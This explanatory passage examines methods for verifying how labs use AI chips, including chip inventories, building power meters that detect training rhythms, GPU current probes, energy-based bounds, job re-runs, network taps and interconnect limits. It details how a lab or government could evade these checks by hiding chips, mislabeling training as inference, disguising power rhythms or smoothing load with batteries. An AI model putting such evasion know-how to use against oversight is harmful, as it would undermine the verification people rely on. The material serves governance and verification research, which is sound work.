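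The calculation is reliable only if the chip inventory is complete. With 2,000 undeclared H100s, the lab could reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months while the accounts for its declared machines still balanced. The total also stays correct if a lab declares work under the wrong type, as the lab described earlier did when it recorded most of its training as inference. The sample in the third step is meant to catch such mislabeling.

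Repeated computation is harder to judge. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them when needed. After a crash, the lab also repeats the work done since its last checkpoint. If these repeats raise a declared run of 10^25 operations to 1.5 × 10^25 on the hardware, the lab will use 50% more GPU-hours than the run seems to need. A dishonest lab could claim the same repeats to hide 5 × 10^24 operations of undeclared training. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as one of the practical problems that compute accounting has to solve.

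No single measurement tests every part of a job record:

| Entry in the scheduler's records | Outside check | What would contradict the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs in the cluster | Inspection | A GPU in the building that no cluster's records include |
| Start and end of a large job | Power meter | A heavy load while the records show idle GPUs |
| Project or type of job | Power meter, or re-running part of the job | Signs of training in a job recorded as inference |
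| Servers assigned to a job | Network taps between servers | Constant traffic between servers in supposedly separate jobs |
| Work done for outside customers | Network taps on the building's outside links | Data leaving the building that no declared job explains |

### Inspecting the chips

The simplest check is to send people to count the GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how rival governments could do this. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Each country would declare its AI data centers and keep a register of the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the unique identifiers of a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips afterwards. They could also monitor the gates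 for chips entering or leaving, much as US and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of missile plants.

A verifier could use the same visit to check the scheduler's list of servers. The verifier would pick GPUs on the floor and ask the lab which cluster each belongs to, to find machines missing from the records. The verifier would also pick servers from the list and ask to see them, to find any that exist only in the records.

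Scher and Thiergart rate a chip register and an identity check as highly feasible within a year, and monitoring at the gates within two years. Chips that report their own location by exchanging timed signals with distant servers would take two to four years. The starting inventory is the hard part because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

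Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about, and Scher and Thiergart expect searches for secret data centers to be effective mainly for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. The second cluster in the earlier example, which the researcher's lab kept out of its records, would be well below that at 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, with whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as a backup. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready to use, but how well these programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

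### The rhythm of training in a power meter

Once the verifier knows which chips a building contains, it can measure their power use from outside the computers. The researcher's 20,000 GPUs can draw 14 megawatts, so a job that size should show up in the building's load when it starts and ends. A power meter can also help identify the type of work. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter could detect training in a data center that had declared only inference.

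In an ordinary large training run, all the GPUs compute at the same time, then exchange results before the next step. They draw more power while computing than while exchanging data, so the building's load rises and falls about once a second. Inference servers constantly add and drop users' requests, which blurs any regular pattern in their power use.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. To simulate training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu had built to study how AI affects the electricity grid. Each training step takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of the step, and power falls by about 30 percent while the GPUs exchange data. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in step length, because one overheated or faulty GPU can hold up all the others.

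The simulated site gives 90 percent of its peak power to one main job and divides the rest among eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The main job is training in half the recordings and inference in the other half. The verifier owns the meter, and the lab can't tamper with it. The meter takes 20 readings a second, and each recording lasts five minutes.

A test for one fixed frequency works badly once the rhythm drifts. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint signal as its frequency changes:

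1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Score each frequency by how far it stands out from the typical level in its frame.
4. Consider every possible path that takes one frequency from each frame. Add up the scores along the path and subtract a point for each step up or down in frequency.
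5. Divide the best path's total by the number of frames. If the result exceeds a threshold, report training.

The subtraction in the fourth step favors a rhythm that changes slowly. Random noise can produce a high score in one frame but rarely produces 36 in a row at nearby frequencies.

At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 percent of the inference recordings, the tracker detected every undisguised training run with moderate drift and 96 percent with extreme drift. Even a small drift cut the detection rate of the better of two fixed-frequency tests from 98 percent to 59 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths out the rhythm and cuts detection to about a third.

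A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would give an honest site about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into one running test, designed to flag no more than one honest site in 1,000, however long the verifier monitored them.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the main training run. Most barely affected the tracker. The exception was making the amount of work in each training step extremely uneven, and they tested two versions of it:

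| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings that escape detection | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

Neither version slows the GPUs down, but the model learns less from each operation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this penalty by training a small, 30-million-parameter language model, and nobody has shown that it is the same for a leading model. Better tuning reduced the second version's penalty only to 81 percent. About one run in eight evaded this test for the whole day, and most of those would have evaded it indefinitely.

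The extra computing also makes a disguised run easier to find by compute accounting. If the researcher's lab needs 93 percent more operations to get the model it wanted to train with 10^25 FLOP, it has to hide 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. At 2.9 million missing GPU-hours a month, the run takes nearly five months instead of two and a half.

This would be only a modest obstacle to a government violating an international treaty, though. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take 100 times as long. They had doubted that power readings alone could distinguish training from inference, because a government could accept slower training to disguise it. The simulations suggest that the disguise requires more computing than they had expected, but a rich government could still afford to double its computing.

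The tracker can also flag jobs that aren't training. It responds to a regular rhythm, which large batches of inference or a GPU's own power-control loop can produce too. In a separate test with a richer set of measurements, five kinds of load that trained no model still registered as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a job, but it doesn't prove that the lab lied.

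Batteries or other energy storage could smooth the load before it reaches the meter. The verifier could then place a second meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

The study's biggest weakness is its reliance on simulated data. Its model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to write their own model of inference and have not compared it with real traces. A site whose inference is more strongly periodic than they assumed would set off more false alarms. Before relying on the method, a verifier would need recordings from real clusters known to be running only inference.

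### A probe on the GPU's power cables

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from only one GPU, an NVIDIA H200. They clamped a current probe around its power cables and recorded 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models in training and inference, and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

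This figure measures something different from the tracker's 96 percent, which is the share of training runs caught in the hardest undisguised case. The two studies also use different signals. A probe this close to the chip can detect a distinctive dip in power when the GPU updates the model's parameters, whereas a building-wide meter detects the power draw of thousands of GPUs rising and falling together.

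Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the other. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that lower rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

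The provider telemetry discussed earlier passes through software that a lab can control, so a lab could replay readings from an approved job. The verifier owns the probe, which avoids this problem, but the probe requires access inside the lab's servers. Putting one on each of 20,000 GPUs would be a large installation. A verifier could fit probes to a random selection of GPUs and use the building's meter for the rest, though nobody has tested this combination. The probe also needs testing on other GPUs, since all the results come from one card.

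### How much work the same energy can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy is a poor measure of total computing, so a verifier cannot reliably convert the electricity bill into FLOP and skip the job records. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values the chip was multiplying.

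Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the lab declared, and that they really ran in a 16-bit format. On the A100, each could still have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An honest lab might have used the higher amount, so the verifier has to accept it. A dishonest lab might have used the lower amount and spent the difference on hidden work. Two limits apply to that work:

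- **Energy:** hidden operations ≤ (unexplained energy in the declared work + uncertainty about the machine's overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation
- **Time:** hidden operations ≤ the time the declared work leaves free × the peak rate for hidden work

The lab could have hidden at most the smaller of the two results. More declared work provides more unexplained energy but leaves less free time, so the lab can hide the most at an intermediate level of declared work. On the A100, that level is 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work could then equal 1.16 times what the whole chip can do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast.

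This worst case may not be achievable in practice, since it assumes that every quantity favors the lab at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran matched pairs of honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy, and in these tests they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

A verifier with more information can do better:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Most work a lab could hide, as a share of capacity |
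|---|---|
| The number and format of declared operations | 1.16 |
| The energy those operations use, from re-running them at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads tested | 0.071 |
| The GPU was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

The second row requires a way to observe the GPU's clock speed from outside, and no such method is ready. Without one, the bound stays at about 1. An antenna near the rack might eventually detect the clock speed.

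Even the most favorable bound is too loose to rule out a violation. If it held for the researcher's cluster, it would still allow for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.059 of the 30-day BF16 capacity. That is not much less than the 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP that the missing GPU-hours could have produced in the worked example. Kimpson and colleagues also measured A100s, not H100s, and have not worked out the bound for many GPUs sharing power and cooling. A verifier can therefore use total energy to question an implausible job record, but not to certify the total number of operations.

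### Re-running part of a declared job

A verifier can check directly what a job did by having part of it rerun. The lab saves the job's code and data, and copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier chooses a segment of the job, a trusted data center reruns it, and the results should match the copy the lab saved at the end of that segment. This could confirm that a job labeled "inference" was inference, or that a declared training run used the stated model and data.

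The verifier can check a random sample of the recorded work instead of repeating all of it. If a fraction p of the work is falsely recorded, k random checks find at least one false item with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 4 percent of a year's recorded GPU-hours were actually part of a hidden run, the verifier needs 74 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the share is 0.8 percent, it needs 373. These figures assume that each check reliably recognizes a false record.

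The verifier should sample GPU-hours at random rather than job records. If a log contains 10,000 small jobs and one enormous one, a random sample of 150 records has only a 1.5 percent chance of including the enormous job.

The main obstacle is the trusted data center. The lab must trust that nobody there will steal its code, and the verifier must trust that the lab hasn't tampered with the machines. Ideally, the center would report only whether the results matched and the answers to a few agreed questions. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" between rival states and say work on it would have to begin early. A domestic regulator that a lab already trusts with confidential information might find it easier to set one up.

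AI calculations don't always give exactly the same result twice, so a verifier who re-runs a job has to decide how close a match is close enough. A lab could also design code or data to pass a re-run dishonestly, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem. The verifier can't select a job that is missing from the records, so they need the chip count as well as re-runs.

### Network taps

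A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest placing taps between AI chips and comparing the traffic with what the declared jobs should produce. Constant traffic between inference jobs recorded as separate would reveal that they were parts of one training run, the ruse described earlier. The taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to each chip. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared jobs.

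Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Their device would work in three stages:

1. It rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as unused header fields and the exact timing.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The lab keeps the data.
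3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and the lab sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the declared jobs really produced it.

Passive optical splitters let the lab see everything the device sends to the verifier, so the lab can confirm that no confidential data leaves with the hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

These taps would be a good check on jobs that the lab records as serving customers, because the answers have to leave the building. They are meant to stop the lab from getting a finished model out after a hidden training run, though they can't prevent the run itself. They work only if inspectors make sure that nobody adds another cable or carries out a drive. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design, and they expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration device. A full installation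 would also need storage for all the data that the verifier might ask for.

Baker and colleagues judge that labs could probably get around taps and power sensors until researchers make substantial progress on these problems. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development.

### Making the unexplained hours less useful

Since no method accounts for every GPU-hour, the verifier could also make the unexplained hours less useful for training. The simplest way is to switch off GPUs that the lab isn't using. A meter can confirm that they draw no power, so the verifier can remove their hours from the calculation.

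For GPUs that stay on, Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the network. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the data that GPUs exchange in a large training run. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. As long as the groups stayed separate, the verifier would be much less worried about 2.9 million missing GPU-hours.

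Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce limits on connection speeds with slightly modified networking equipment and cameras, without seeing any of a lab's code. The lab would lose flexibility, because slow connections could also obstruct permitted work such as generating video. The limits would be less effective if developers learned to train leading models with far less communication between GPUs.
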